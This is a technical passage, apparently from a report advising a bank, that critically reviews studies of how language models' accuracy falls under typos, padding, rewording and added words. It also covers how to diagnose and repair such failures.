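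The 99.8% comes from GPT-5's ratings, and the experts seem to have been stricter. Their judgments agreed with GPT-5's in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 accepted nearly everything, most of the remaining 6% must be cases that the experts rejected, assuming both were answering the same yes-or-no question. GPT-5 is also one of the models under test, and it may accept damaged questions that it can reconstruct but other readers can't.

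### Separating hard questions from sensitivity to wording

Results can vary because some questions are harder than others, or because a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. Brittlebench separates these two sources. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under variant j, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average of the variances within each question

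The first part measures item difficulty and the second measures prompt sensitivity. Take two questions with four variants each:

| Question | Results | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two questions' averages are 0.25 above and below their mean of 0.75, so their variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The average variance within the questions is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. The sum of the two is 0.1875, which is also the variance of all eight results, 0.75 × 0.25. Prompt sensitivity, the variance within questions, accounts for two-thirds of the total.

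Romanou and colleagues call this share a brittleness score, and it is easy to misread. Adding a third question that the model always gets wrong lowers it from two-thirds to one-third, although the model reacts to wording exactly as before. In the bank's typo test, prompt sensitivity accounts for 22% of the variance, but accuracy drops by only 4 points and the flip rate is 8%.

Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A harsher set of changes would raise these shares, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, so the scores are comparable only between models tested on the same changes.

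The full formula also has a third part, for variation between identical runs. Wang calls this prediction noise and found that, when comparing two models, it was often larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Brittlebench ran each version only once, so it can't estimate this part. Any such variation is counted in the prompt-sensitivity part, which Romanou and colleagues therefore describe as an upper bound.

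### What Brittlebench found

The table gives the average accuracy drop, in percentage points, across the six benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 (78.6% on originals) | GPT-5 (74.0%) | Llama 3.1 8B (43.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Dropped common words | 4.6 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
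| Runs of spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Merged words | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Split words | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Padding with quotation marks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Padding with spaces | −1.5 | −0.8 | 3.6 |
| Padding with line breaks | −1.0 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | −1.8 |
| Changed vocabulary | 0.1 | 4.8 | −2.7 |
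| Changed syntax | 0.4 | 5.7 | −1.8 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | −3.2 |

The headline finding, that average performance falls by up to about 21%, comes from padding with quotation marks on Llama 3.1 8B. (The March version of the paper reported 12%.) The figure is in percentage points. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of about half the model's correct answers. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same padding lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points.

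Llama 3.1 8B's score of 21.9% is about what guessing would achieve with four or five options per question, and with worked examples and quotation marks it fell to 10.7%. Confusion alone would not normally put a score so far below chance. An appendix describes a procedure in which a program reads only the answer inside a special tag. If these runs used it, part of the loss may come from missing or malformed tags. The bank would still count such a reply as a failure, because its software couldn't act on it, but the fix would be different.

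Romanou and colleagues summarise each group of changes by its largest drop. For Claude Opus 4.5, the largest drops were 6.5 points for word-level changes, 1.9 for padding, 1.6 for added context and 0.4 for paraphrasing. For GPT-5, they were 9.3, 0.8, 4.8 and 5.7. A group of six changes has more chances to produce a large drop than a group of three, so this summary tends to make the smaller groups look less harmful. Averaged over all 15 changes, Claude lost about 1.5 points and GPT-5 about 4. Claude's largest loss came from the runs of spaces, which are among the least realistic changes in the set.

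GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning to save time and money, so its results may understate what the model can do when it reasons for longer. Oddly, nearly every change except padding lowered its score by about 3.5 to 6 points, including free paraphrases and extra spaces around punctuation, which barely affected Claude. GPT-5 may be that sensitive to any change to the question, but an unusually good single run on the original questions, or a small difference in how the runs were set up, could also produce a fairly constant loss. A second run on the originals would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

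The experts' doubts about the altered questions matter for Claude's results. If 6% of the questions with typos, dropped words, merged words or split words had lost something essential, and Claude could only guess at those, its accuracy would fall by about three points, roughly its average loss under these four changes. This estimate is pessimistic, since Claude could probably repair many of the damaged questions.

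The revised paper gives 95% intervals for the largest drops. For word-level changes, they are 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues obtained them by resampling the six benchmarks, so the intervals reflect how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much it would vary with other questions or in a repeat run.

A separate experiment used typos, dropped words and runs of spaces to test whether Claude became more robust when it reasoned in writing before answering. Across 83,870 paired results, Claude was right only with written reasoning in 3,413 cases and right only when answering directly in 1,454. McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is 787.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the higher accuracy. The gain in robustness was much smaller. The input changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 percentage points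 with direct answering and by 2.38 with written reasoning.

Both figures are well below the table's average of 5.1 points for the same three changes. This is presumably because the experiment pooled all the questions, which gives the largest benchmark the most weight, whereas the table weights each benchmark equally. The experiment also left out answers that the program couldn't read. So two accuracy drops for the same model and the same changes can differ by a factor of nearly two, even within one paper.

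Brittlebench also includes two tasks in which the model writes a free-form answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the damaged text into its program, for instance by splitting a variable name, and the program failed to run. The bank could have the same kind of failure if its software copied a misspelt name or account number from a message into another system. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B lost only 3.2 points from word-level changes and gained 11.8 from added context.

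### When a change reorders the models

Many companies use benchmarks to choose a model, so Romanou and colleagues also checked whether changing the questions altered the ranking. A single kind of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This comparison did not include GPT-5 and Claude.

An altered order can mean anything from one swap between neighbours to a complete reversal. The paper also reports rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap places. Without worked examples in the prompt, adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, so the rankings hardly changed. Padding with line breaks (0.63) or quotation marks (0.67) changed them much more.

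Some of the six models score so closely that a little noise could reverse their order. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, are less than two points apart on the original questions. Brittlebench doesn't report how often the order would also change in a repeat run or with a new sample of questions, so it's unknown how much of the 63% is due to the changes made to the questions. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models (15 pairs) on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models is better hold up only after accounting for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions.

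If the bank is choosing between two models, it can avoid most of this difficulty by running both on the same misspelt messages and applying McNemar's test to the cases that only one model gets right. A model that leads by one point on clean text but trails by four on misspelt text is probably the worse choice for customers who write on their phones, provided the confidence interval for the four-point gap excludes zero.

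## What tests of current models and applications have found

Published tests disagree about how much typos matter. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 percentage points when a program misspelt 10% of the words. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) misspelt 10% of the words in French text, and their six open models lost 0.89 to 4.02 points. A bank might postpone a launch if it expected the larger loss, but not bother to test if it expected the smaller one. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built their tests.

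### Two tests with 10% of words misspelt

The English test uses four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (how to do everyday physical tasks), HellaSwag (how a text continues) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A program picks 10% of the words and makes one error in each, either a neighbouring-key typo or a swap of two adjacent characters. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each benchmark three times, with different random choices each time. GPT-5.4 answered only 100 from each.

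The French test covers seven tasks, including reading comprehension, product reviews and mathematics. Yu and colleagues wrote two altered versions of each question, a lighter one with some errors and a heavier one with the same errors plus more. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

In the English test, Qwen3.5-9B lost 13.7 points to neighbouring-key typos, more than three times the largest loss in the French test. The French test included a Qwen3 model of about the same size, so model quality doesn't explain the gap.

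The French test is gentler in several ways. Its program never changes a number. It also leaves out questions with too few words to edit, and longer texts give a model more context for working out a misspelt word. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer and takes the most probable, so the model doesn't have to write an answer that could fail because of its format. Two language models screened every altered question, and human reviewers audited a sample of 210, so this test was checked more carefully than the other.

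The French paper's overall losses are even smaller, at 0.63 to 1.79 points for the heavier versions. These figures average the effect of typos with the effects of two milder changes, missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") and missing accents ("ecole" for "école"). For four of the six models, the overall loss in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Typos that change a number

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested models on mathematics problems in which a program had swapped characters, and some swaps changed the correct answer. If a baker sells 48 rolls and a swap turns the number into 84, a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit. A follow-up analysis looked at 237 cases in which one of the small models had solved a problem correctly on clean text. When a swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't.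 Misspelt words therefore do reduce small models' accuracy, but the published drop also includes problems whose correct answer had changed.

The table gives the accuracy lost on each benchmark, in percentage points. The figures for the small models are averages over all four.

| Benchmark | Small models: neighbouring key | Small models: swap | GPT-5.4, no reasoning: neighbouring key | GPT-5.4, no reasoning: swap | GPT-5.4, high reasoning: neighbouring key | GPT-5.4, high reasoning: swap |
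|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9.2 | 7.2 | 11 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16.3 | 16.2 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 13.6 | 14.9 | 6 | −3 | 23 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 12.9 | 24.2 | 4 | 15 | 9 | 23 |

The paper concludes that multi-step mathematics is the most vulnerable task. At this typo rate, the table supports that conclusion only for swaps, which are known to have altered numbers. With neighbouring-key typos, the small models lost the most on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost the least on GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematics.

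Altered numbers could explain all of the 15 points that GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost from swaps on GSM8K. If a typical problem contains two numbers with more than one digit, and each word has a 10% chance of a swap, about 19% of the problems would contain a changed number. This estimate is rough, but anyone who uses the 15-point figure should first remove the problems with altered numbers.

The paper doesn't say whether neighbouring-key typos also changed digits. GPT-5.4's loss of only 4 points suggests that they mostly didn't. If the program had treated digits like letters, these typos would probably have caused a larger loss than swaps did, because they could also have changed single-digit numbers, which a swap can't do.

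### One model, four results

The English paper tests Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K several times, always with errors in 10% of the words, and the results differ enormously:

| Experiment | Problems | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Check on prompt length | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Attempts at repair | 100 | 81% | 65% | 67% |
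| Changes inside the model | 100 | 80% | 42% | – |

Accuracy on clean text was almost the same in the two larger experiments, but neighbouring-key typos lowered it by 18.0 points in one and 5.2 in the other. Swaps lowered it by 27.8 and 1.2 points respectively. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it does mention that its repair experiments used different questions and prompt templates, and that one set of tests used a separately written program to make the typos. A similar difference in the prompt or the program is the most likely cause. "10% of words misspelt" is too vague a description of a test for someone else to predict its result. The bank would need the program, the prompt and some sample outputs to compare its own loss with a published one.

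### More typos, larger losses

The typo rate itself has a strong effect. The same paper tested the four small models at four rates, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy under neighbouring-key typos fell as follows:

| Words misspelt | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| 5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 70.6% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 46.1% |
| 30% | 54.9% | 19.1% |

The typing studies suggest that most people misspell no more than about one word in ten, so the 5% and 10% rows are closest to ordinary use. The bottom row also exaggerates the difference between the benchmarks, because guessing alone would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the mathematics problems.

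### Reasoning before answering

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos when it reasoned before answering, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to work out what the writer meant. With reasoning set to high, its average accuracy fell from 90.5% on clean text to 75.8% on text with neighbouring-key typos, a loss of 14.7 points, compared with a loss of 9.3 points without reasoning. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage from typos.

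The evidence for this is weak. The two losses differ by about 22 questions out of 400, and 17 of those were in HellaSwag. On PIQA, reasoning cut the loss from 16 points to 8. If the two losses varied independently, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 10 points at best, and would reach zero if many answers had also changed from wrong to right.

Swaps may look more harmful than they are because some of them alter numbers. On GSM8K, swaps lowered scores by 23 points with reasoning and 15 without. A model that works carefully through the altered problem will reach the new correct answer, which the test counts as wrong. A less careful model may sometimes ignore an odd number such as "06" and give the expected answer.

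In other tests, reasoning reduced the loss. The paper also reports tests of the older GPT-4o, which was told either to answer directly or to write out its reasoning. Neighbouring-key typos lowered its average score across BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag by 9.7 points with direct answers and 5.7 with written reasoning. In Brittlebench, written reasoning slightly reduced the loss for Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody can yet predict whether turning on reasoning will make a service more or less robust to typos, so the bank should test the setting it plans to use.

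### Larger models

Within a model family, larger models lose less accuracy. On the heavier versions of the French test, Qwen3 lost 1.79 points at 8 billion parameters, 1.31 at 14 billion and 0.68 at 32 billion. Gemma 3 lost 1.34 points at 4 billion, 1.16 at 12 billion and about 0.6 at 27 billion. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, but the order is the same in both families.

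The English test included Llama 3.3 70B on a few benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. Neighbouring-key typos lowered its score by one point on both BoolQ and GSM8K, far less than the smaller Llama model lost in the main comparison. On another 100 GSM8K problems, its score fell by five points, which shows how much results from such small samples vary.

Comparing models from different families is riskier, because the bank can't assume that the model with the best general scores will also handle typos best. GPT-5.4 is stronger overall than Llama 3.3 70B, but without reasoning it lost 11 points on BoolQ, while Llama lost one.

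Llama 3.3 70B also did well on two kinds of error that can occur in dictated and scanned messages. When a program replaced 20% of the words with others that sound the same, accuracy was 89% on BoolQ and 94% on GSM8K, compared with 88% and 95% on clean text. With simulated scanning errors in 20% of the words, accuracy was 91% on BoolQ and 93% on GSM8K. However, a program made these errors by rule, whereas a crumpled letter photographed in poor light may lose whole lines.

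Llama 3.3 70B's score on Chinese school mathematics fell from 94% to 64% when a program replaced 10% of the characters with neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. This is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary Chinese typing errors, because many people type Chinese by sound and so tend to enter wrong characters that sound like the right ones.

### Sorting short requests

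*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* reports the published test closest to the bank's sorter. Models with up to 9 billion parameters sort voice assistant requests into 60 categories. The requests average about seven words, so damage to one word can remove much of the information. The robustness test uses 500 requests and one set of random typos.

The paper reports typo losses from 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points among the 28 stronger models, but these figures are probably not percentage points. With 500 requests, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 points, so it can't fall by 1.3, 11.7 or 25.9. These three figures fit if they are percentages of each model's original accuracy:

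| Model | Clean accuracy | Published loss | Probable loss in points | Probable accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 61.6% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 8.4 | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 13.4 | 38.4% |

The paper recommends Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for services whose users make many typos, because typos reduce its accuracy least. But on this reading, Qwen2-7B-Instruct sorts slightly more of the misspelt requests correctly, and far more of the clean ones. Even if the published losses are percentage points, the two models would be only one point apart on misspelt requests. The bank should compare the models' accuracy on the messages it expects to receive, as well as the size of the drop.

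Converting every request to lower case changed accuracy by exactly 0.0 for all 28 models. A real change to the text would almost certainly have altered a few of the 14,000 answers. The most likely explanation is that the requests were already in lower case. If so, the test doesn't show whether capital letters matter, and the bank should keep the lower-case row in its own plan.

Swapping neighbouring words lowered performance by 2.2 on average, in the paper's units, and removing punctuation had almost no effect. The robustness tests covered only the voice-assistant requests, but the paper also reports accuracy on unaltered inputs from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories. The best of the 41 models classified 70.8% correctly. For small models like these, choosing among many similar categories causes more errors than typos do.

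### Politeness, insults and stray words

Customers who have lost money may be rude, and others may be very polite. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, mathematics and academic subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or one of three levels of insult. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

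In the main experiment, the models could answer with only one token. Shimgekar and colleagues repeated the test with answers of any length, and most of the effect disappeared. The table gives accuracy for the two commercial models:

| Added word | GPT-5-nano, one token | GPT-5-nano, free answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one token | Gemini 2.5 Flash, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 76.2% | 59.1% | 79.4% |
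| Polite | 63.3% | 75.8% | 59.9% | 80.4% |
| Random | 60.3% | 74.6% | 45.9% | 77.7% |
| Mild insult | 62.9% | 75.3% | 59.6% | 79.3% |
| Strong insult | 62.0% | 75.3% | 46.9% | 77.5% |

A random word lowered Gemini's score by 13.2 points when it had to answer in one token, but by only 1.7 when it could write freely. A sorter that replies with only a category name is closer to the one-token test, so the bank can't dismiss the larger losses. The bank could let the model write a sentence before the category and check whether the results vary less.

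The paper gives its accuracy losses as percentages of the original accuracy, which makes them look larger than they would in percentage points. For example, the 36.14% loss for Gemma 2 2B under strong insults is a fall from 24.4% to 15.6%, or 8.8 percentage points.

Accuracy fell as insults got stronger for four of the seven models, a trend that Shimgekar and colleagues emphasise. But in the one-token test, random words lowered accuracy more than the strongest insults did for six of the seven. The presence of an irrelevant word at the end of a question therefore seems to matter at least as much as the word's tone. Position matters too, since moving the strong insult from the end to the start reduced GPT-5-nano's relative loss from 4.2% to 0.15%. Few customers end a complaint with a random word such as "banana", so the polite and insulting words are more relevant to the bank.

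*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* found that fillers such as "um" and "you know" did almost no harm. At the 10% rate, they changed the small models' average accuracy by less than one point on each benchmark. Even at 30%, no model lost as much as five points on any benchmark. The paper didn't test fillers on GPT-5.4.

### Confidence in misspelt messages

Many services use the model's confidence to decide which cases a person should handle. The bank might let the software route messages on its own when the model gives its chosen category a probability of at least 40%, and send the rest to staff. This works only if a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy for misspelt messages as for clean ones.

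Yu and colleagues found that a model's confidence can become a less reliable guide to its accuracy when the input is altered. When Qwen3-14B was between 40% and 50% confident, it was right on 50.9% of the original French questions but only 33.6% of the more heavily altered versions. Its average confidence was about 46% in both cases. A confidence threshold set in this range using clean input would therefore let through more errors than expected on altered input. Above 80% confidence, accuracy on clean and altered questions remained close.

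Two overall measures of the quality of a model's probabilities, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, also worsened for all six models. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcome. Negative log-likelihood penalises a model heavily for giving the correct answer a low probability. Lower is better for both. Qwen3-8B's Brier score, for example, rose from 0.370 to 0.388. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the decline in the quality of their probabilities wasn't consistently smaller. Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B, but its negative log-likelihood increased more.

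Most of the newly wrong answers came from questions where the model had originally given its top two choices nearly equal probability. To make its test more efficient, the bank could record the gap in probability between the top two categories for each clean message and have staff read more of the messages with small gaps, since typos are most likely to change how the model classifies them.

### Code generation and whole applications

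In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) measure how far a request for code can change before the model fails. Their program makes many altered versions of a request, sorts them by distance from the original and tries the closest first. It stops when the model produces code that behaves sufficiently differently from the code it produced for the original request.

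If the model copes with versions of a request at distances 1 and 2 but fails at distance 3, its last success is at 2 and its first failure is at 3. Paul and colleagues average each of these distances over all the requests in the benchmark. They need both because wordings come in separate steps, so there may be no version between the last success and the first failure.

Models were less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics, such as programs that do several things at once. A team building a coding assistant should therefore test more wordings of its hardest requests. The study tested Gemini Pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, which developers have long since replaced, so its ranking of them is of little use now. Its measure, like the result of a search, doesn't give the share of wordings that fail.

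None of these studies tests a complete application like the bank's, where a web form, a spelling corrector and checks on the output surround the model. The surrounding code can reduce the losses, for instance by correcting a typo before the model reads it, or increase them by passing damaged text to another system.

The evidence on strong commercial models is also narrow. GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model in these studies, and its results rest on 400 questions in each setting. Brittlebench adds GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of these studies covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since. A bank that chooses one of those newer models can use the studies to design its own test, but not to estimate how much performance the model would lose.

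## Finding the cause of failures and repairing them

When the bank's own test shows a loss of accuracy, the tester has to find out why messages failed before anyone can choose a repair. Suppose the software filed this version of the stolen-card message, from the mixed row of the test plan, under card payments:

"someone used mycard in a shop i have nevr visted please block it today"

It contains five changes: lower case, missing punctuation, a merged word and two typos.

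### Narrowing down one failure

The tester can first apply each change to the original message on its own. If the software fails only with "nevr", that misspelling is the likely cause. Some failures need a combination of changes, so all five versions may pass. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions altered with pairs of changes. Pairs generally reduced accuracy more than single changes did. In some cases a pair lowered it by about 45 percentage points, and the effect could depend on which change came first.

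To find a combination, the tester works backwards from the failing message, undoing one edit at a time. The tester leaves the edit undone if the software still fails, and puts it back if the category returns to fraud. At the end, every remaining edit is necessary for the failure. The result might be "Someone used mycard in a shop I have nevr visited. Please block it today." For a letter with 40 scanning errors, undoing half of them at a time is quicker. If a single error is responsible, about six runs will find it. The tester should repeat each run a few times, since a borderline message can change category without any edit.

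The instruction needs a separate check. If a developer has recently reworded it, the tester runs the clean and misspelt messages under both the old and new versions. If the only failure is the misspelt message under the new version, the rewording has made the service more sensitive to typos. If the clean message also fails under the new version, the typos aren't the main problem.

The tester should also read exactly what went into the model and what came out. A spelling corrector may have turned "visted" into "vested" before the model received it, or the model may have answered "Fraud report", which the bank's program didn't recognise.

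### What a typo does to the tokens

A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives the model a number for each one. Suppose the vocabulary contains "visited" but not "visted". The tokeniser then has to build the misspelt word from shorter entries:

| Word | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| visited | visited |
| visted | v + ist + ed |

The exact pieces depend on the tokeniser. The token "visited" appeared many times in the model's training data, but these three pieces rarely appeared in a row. Researchers call this splitting "fragmentation". In one example from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, typos expanded a mathematics problem from 48 tokens to 63. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct answer, 14, to the clean version, but for the version with typos it answered 4, a number it had copied from the problem.

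Typos therefore both break up words and make the input longer. To separate the two effects, the same paper tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 mathematics problems, each in five versions. One version added neutral words to match the token count of the misspelt versions. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens as a share of the original tokens.

| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
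|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Fillers such as "um" | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral extra words | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

This experiment gives little support to the paper's conclusion that fragmentation, not length, causes the errors. Neighbouring-key typos lowered accuracy by only two points more than the neutral words did, which is ten problems out of 500. That difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if at most 26 problems had changed between right and wrong, and typos probably changed more than that. The neutral words lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, though they caused almost no fragmentation. Swapped letters don't fit the conclusion either, because they caused as much fragmentation as neighbouring-key typos but left accuracy higher than the neutral words did.

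The paper therefore relies on a larger analysis of 4,160 cases in which one of four open models had answered correctly on clean text. In a logistic regression, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of an error by 1.93, which would raise a 20% chance of error to about 33%. After the regression accounted for the change in token count, the multiplier was 2.84, and added tokens no longer raised the odds.

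This is much stronger evidence that fragmentation is correlated with errors, but it doesn't show that fragmentation causes them. The regression pools cases with typo rates from 5% to 30% and doesn't control for the rate. A message with more typos has more broken tokens, but also more unreadable words and more altered numbers.

Fragmentation alone doesn't determine how much an input error lowers accuracy. With Llama 3.3 70B, scanning errors in 20% of the words of mathematics problems caused about three times as much fragmentation as letter swaps in 10% of the words. Yet the scanning errors barely lowered accuracy, while the swaps cut it from 95% to 79%. The paper suggests that scanning errors produce more familiar fragments, but altered numbers may also explain part of the difference in accuracy.

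Where the typo falls seems to matter more. In another experiment, the program misspelt either the relevant part of a mathematics problem or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant part, though some of that drop may again come from altered numbers. It fell by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence, a loss small enough that it could be chance. The bank therefore has reason to check which words the failed messages have in common, such as "never" or "stolen", before worrying about the total number of typos.

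### Restoring attention and token content

A language model combines information from different tokens through attention, which gives each token a weight. In the four open models, misspelt fragments received more weight as the typo rate rose. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested whether this misplaced attention or the damaged tokens themselves caused the errors.

The experiment ran each model on a clean problem and on the same problem with swapped letters. It then repeated the misspelt run with parts copied from the clean run. One version copied the attention pattern, another the tokens' numerical representations (their content), and a third both. The table shows the results on 100 problems, in percentage points.

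| Model | Lost to swaps | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Copying only the attention pattern made every model worse, presumably because attention then went to the right position but the token there was wrong. Restoring both attention and content in Llama gained 24 points, while the separate effects add up to only 5 (19 minus 14). The combined effect was larger than the sum in all four models, so attention and content seem to depend on each other.

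The paper's results don't clearly support its further claim that restoring content alone is insufficient. For Llama, restoring content alone recovered 19 of the 34 points, and the margins of error are too wide to show that restoring both was better. For Qwen, restoring both didn't help. The results also come from a single task in which swaps can alter numbers.

### Other evidence from inside models

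Typos can disturb a model even when they can't break up any tokens. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without typos, using a separate token for every character. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. When every word contained a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. The typos couldn't have caused this by breaking up tokens, since each character was already its own token. But commercial models, unlike this one, are trained on text with many typos, so breaking up tokens may still matter for them.

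How much an input change appears to disturb a model internally also depends on what the researcher measures. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared six kinds of change in GPT-2 and small Qwen2.5 models. At a 30% rate, keyboard typos changed the text that GPT-2 generated more than random replacement tokens did, but the random tokens made the input less predictable to the model. Chan and colleagues also warn that typos shift the positions of later tokens, so comparing internal states position by position mixes the effect of new token boundaries with a real change in how the model represents the text. For this reason, they left typos out of their experiment on restoring parts of a clean run. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* instead used an alignment program to match the clean and misspelt tokens approximately.

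Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the effect of splitting more cleanly by leaving the text unchanged and dividing it into different valid tokens, for example "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". OLMo-2 7B, an open model, usually still interpreted the task correctly, but its answers sometimes changed, so splitting a word can affect an answer even when every letter is correct. The differences between the model's internal states for different splits shrank during training but didn't disappear.

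A better test of the fragmentation theory would combine the two methods: split the same words into the same number of pieces with and without a misspelling, leave all numbers unchanged, and compare the errors. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that fragmentation contributes to failures, and that typos do the most harm when they change information that appears nowhere else in the message.

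### Correcting the spelling

The obvious repair is to correct the message before the model reads it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested several ways of doing this on 100 questions per setting, with typos in 10% of the words. The paper reports each result as a share of the lost accuracy. Converted into percentage points, so that each point is one question, the gains and losses are:

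| Repair | BoolQ, neighbouring key | BoolQ, swap | GSM8K, neighbouring key | GSM8K, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to typos before repair | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| "Noise-aware" prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B rewrites the text | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Lost before repair, separate test | 7 | 8 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B rewrites the text | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

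The spelling checker's effects on accuracy are all small enough to be due to chance with 100 questions. It takes little compute and needs no extra call to a model, but it sometimes replaced a misspelt word with a wrong one. A correctly spelt wrong word can do more harm than a typo because it doesn't look unusual. The noise-aware prompt, which presumably warns the model to expect errors, lowered accuracy in all four settings.

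A more elaborate corrector did no better. It flagged words that were rare, surprising or heavily fragmented, and replaced them with similar words from a vocabulary. It was fairly good at finding misspelt words, but restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't reliably improve in any of the eight combinations of four models and two tasks, and it got worse in one. A corrector of this kind can't undo a swap that turns 48 into 84, because both are valid numbers.

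In the bank's messages, a corrector might turn the surname "Smyth" into "Smith" or change a product code into an ordinary word. The bank can limit these errors by protecting names, codes and anything with a digit, and by sending the model both the original and the corrected text.

The bank should also test the corrector on clean messages. Suppose the corrector produces 16 more correct answers per 1,000 misspelt messages but six fewer per 1,000 clean ones. If 10% of customers' messages contain typos, the bank gains 1.6 correct answers per 1,000 messages and loses 5.4, so the corrector makes the service worse overall even though it improves the results of the typo test.

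### Asking a model to restate the message

A language model can be asked to rewrite the message first and, unlike a dictionary, it can use context to work out a misspelt word. In the experiment above, this recovered half of the loss from neighbouring-key typos on mathematics problems, but it reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%. The paper attributes the drop to rewrites that changed the passages the questions were about. That is probably only part of the explanation, because guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. A score of 13% suggests that many final replies didn't contain a readable yes or no.

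A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, avoided this collapse when it did the rewriting. Its rewrites fully recovered the loss from neighbouring-key typos on BoolQ and had no effect in the other three settings.

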